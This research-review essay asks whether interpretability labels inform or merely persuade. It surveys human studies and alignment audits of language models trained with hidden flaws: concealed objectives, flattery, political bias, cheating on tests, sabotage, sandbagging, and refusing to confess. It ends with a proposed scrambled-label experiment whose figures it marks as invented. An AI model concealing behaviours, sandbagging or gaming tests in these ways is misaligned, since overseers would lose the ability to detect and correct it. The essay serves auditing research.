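*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All participants saw the same predictions from the model, but only some also saw its formula.

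People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. One apartment in the study had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than people who hadn't seen it. The difference was small, at roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment (judging by the reported test statistics) and a third in the second.

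The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people more than it persuaded them. When people saw an on-screen note that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had written down their own estimates before seeing the model. Developers could likewise predict how a model will behave before they read its feature labels.

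The participants were laypeople, but specialists make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools that chart how much each input affects a model's predictions. The model predicted whether people had high incomes, and the researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, so the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four participants noticed. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

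Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model, but they had less confidence in the model itself. So they noticed that something was odd, but tended to blame the model rather than the charts.

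A survey of this size could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so rearranging the names may have had some effect on participants' confidence in the explanations. Participants with more years of machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

### Looking for planted flaws

In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a language model and another team has to find it. This is a better test for the dispute over labels because the auditors must produce their own account of the model, and the organisers know whether that account is true.

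In a 2025 audit, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing the reward models used in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered it. Autoencoders were one of several tools in the audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

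Unlike people, AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic says interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agent's success. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same audit, so the results may not carry over to other models.

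Investigators mostly didn't tell true accounts from persuasive ones in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

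With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58% without using activations. Labelled autoencoder features helped little on any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

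Features did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features. The agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, then questioned the model about AI policy. The labels were useful here because the agent treated them as a lead and checked it. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, and two of the tools that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

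In another case, the agent had a relevant label and still missed the flaw. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. One of the autoencoder's features had a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such evidence better.

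Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models in an audit for models that hide their abilities during tests. The human auditors classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three sound ones as hiding their abilities. When the rules also let them train the models, they classified two of five correctly, still slightly worse than tossing a coin.

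In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a more successful audit, in which a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. This audit was easier because the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing. Two harmless models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, since an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would clear both a quarter of the time.

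### How the flaw was trained in

A successful audit shows that the auditors could find a flaw planted in a particular way. In AuditBench, the easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. The rate fell to 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. But some models may have been easier to audit simply because they showed their behaviour more often.

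Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this in July 2026. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained each quirk in seven ways, adjusting the training until the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tested how easily four interpretability tools could reveal the quirk.

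The results still varied widely. One tool is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average fell to 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's normal preference training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. It was 16.3% for new models trained on the answers of models that already had a quirk. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

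Szablewski and colleagues found that no training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest models to read across quirks, tools and base models, although mixing the quirk into normal training often made it harder to find. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a preference for Italian food may leave different traces from a tendency to deceive. Autoencoders gave so little valid signal that they were left out of the main comparison. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the readability of labelled features varies.

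Successful audits support only limited conclusions, because most planted flaws come from a separate round of narrow training added at the end. If that makes them unusually easy to read, auditors will do worse on flaws that arise by themselves. Training with labelled features shapes a model in yet another way, so to show that auditors can still read such a model, a developer would need to plant flaws in models trained with the same features and penalties.

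### Scrambling the labels

When auditors with labels succeed, the labels may have contributed more to their confidence than to their success. A developer could measure this by randomly assigning auditors to three groups. One would see the true labels, another the same labels shuffled among the features, and the third only feature numbers. All groups would have the same time and the same other tools, and no auditor would know whether their labels were genuine. Each auditor would say what was wrong with the model and estimate how likely they were to be right.

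Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Labels | Average confidence | Auditors who were right |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 50% |
| Scrambled | 75% | 30% |
| None | 40% | 30% |

Scrambled labels raised auditors' confidence by 35 percentage points without making them more accurate. True labels raised confidence by only 5 points more than scrambled labels did, but they raised accuracy by 20 points. The true labels were therefore informative, but most of the extra confidence came from having labels to read, whether or not they were true. If confidence in the scrambled group had stayed near 40%, it would have shown that auditors could tell their labels were wrong, and the objection that labels persuade people without informing them would be much weaker.

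The result would depend on how the developer scrambled the labels. If a feature that fires on contracts is labelled "bananas", anyone who reads a few of the texts that activate it will notice, so this tests only whether auditors check at all. Swapping similar labels, such as "honesty" and "apology", would be a harder test and closer to the mistakes labellers make. The audit should also include models without flaws, since a persuasive label may do the most harm by convincing auditors of a flaw that isn't there.

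Kaur and colleagues' survey was a comparison of this kind, but the names were for columns of census data, not features inside a network. It also had no group that saw charts without names, so we can't tell how much confidence the names added. AuditBench compares agents that have autoencoder features with agents that don't, which measures the combined value of the features and their labels. Adding a group with scrambled labels would be fairly easy, because the agents can repeat the audit as often as needed. They would have to give a probability for each guess, since ten guesses without probabilities don't measure confidence. Developers would still need to run the comparison on people, because Anthropic found that its agents sometimes fail in ways that human auditors don't.
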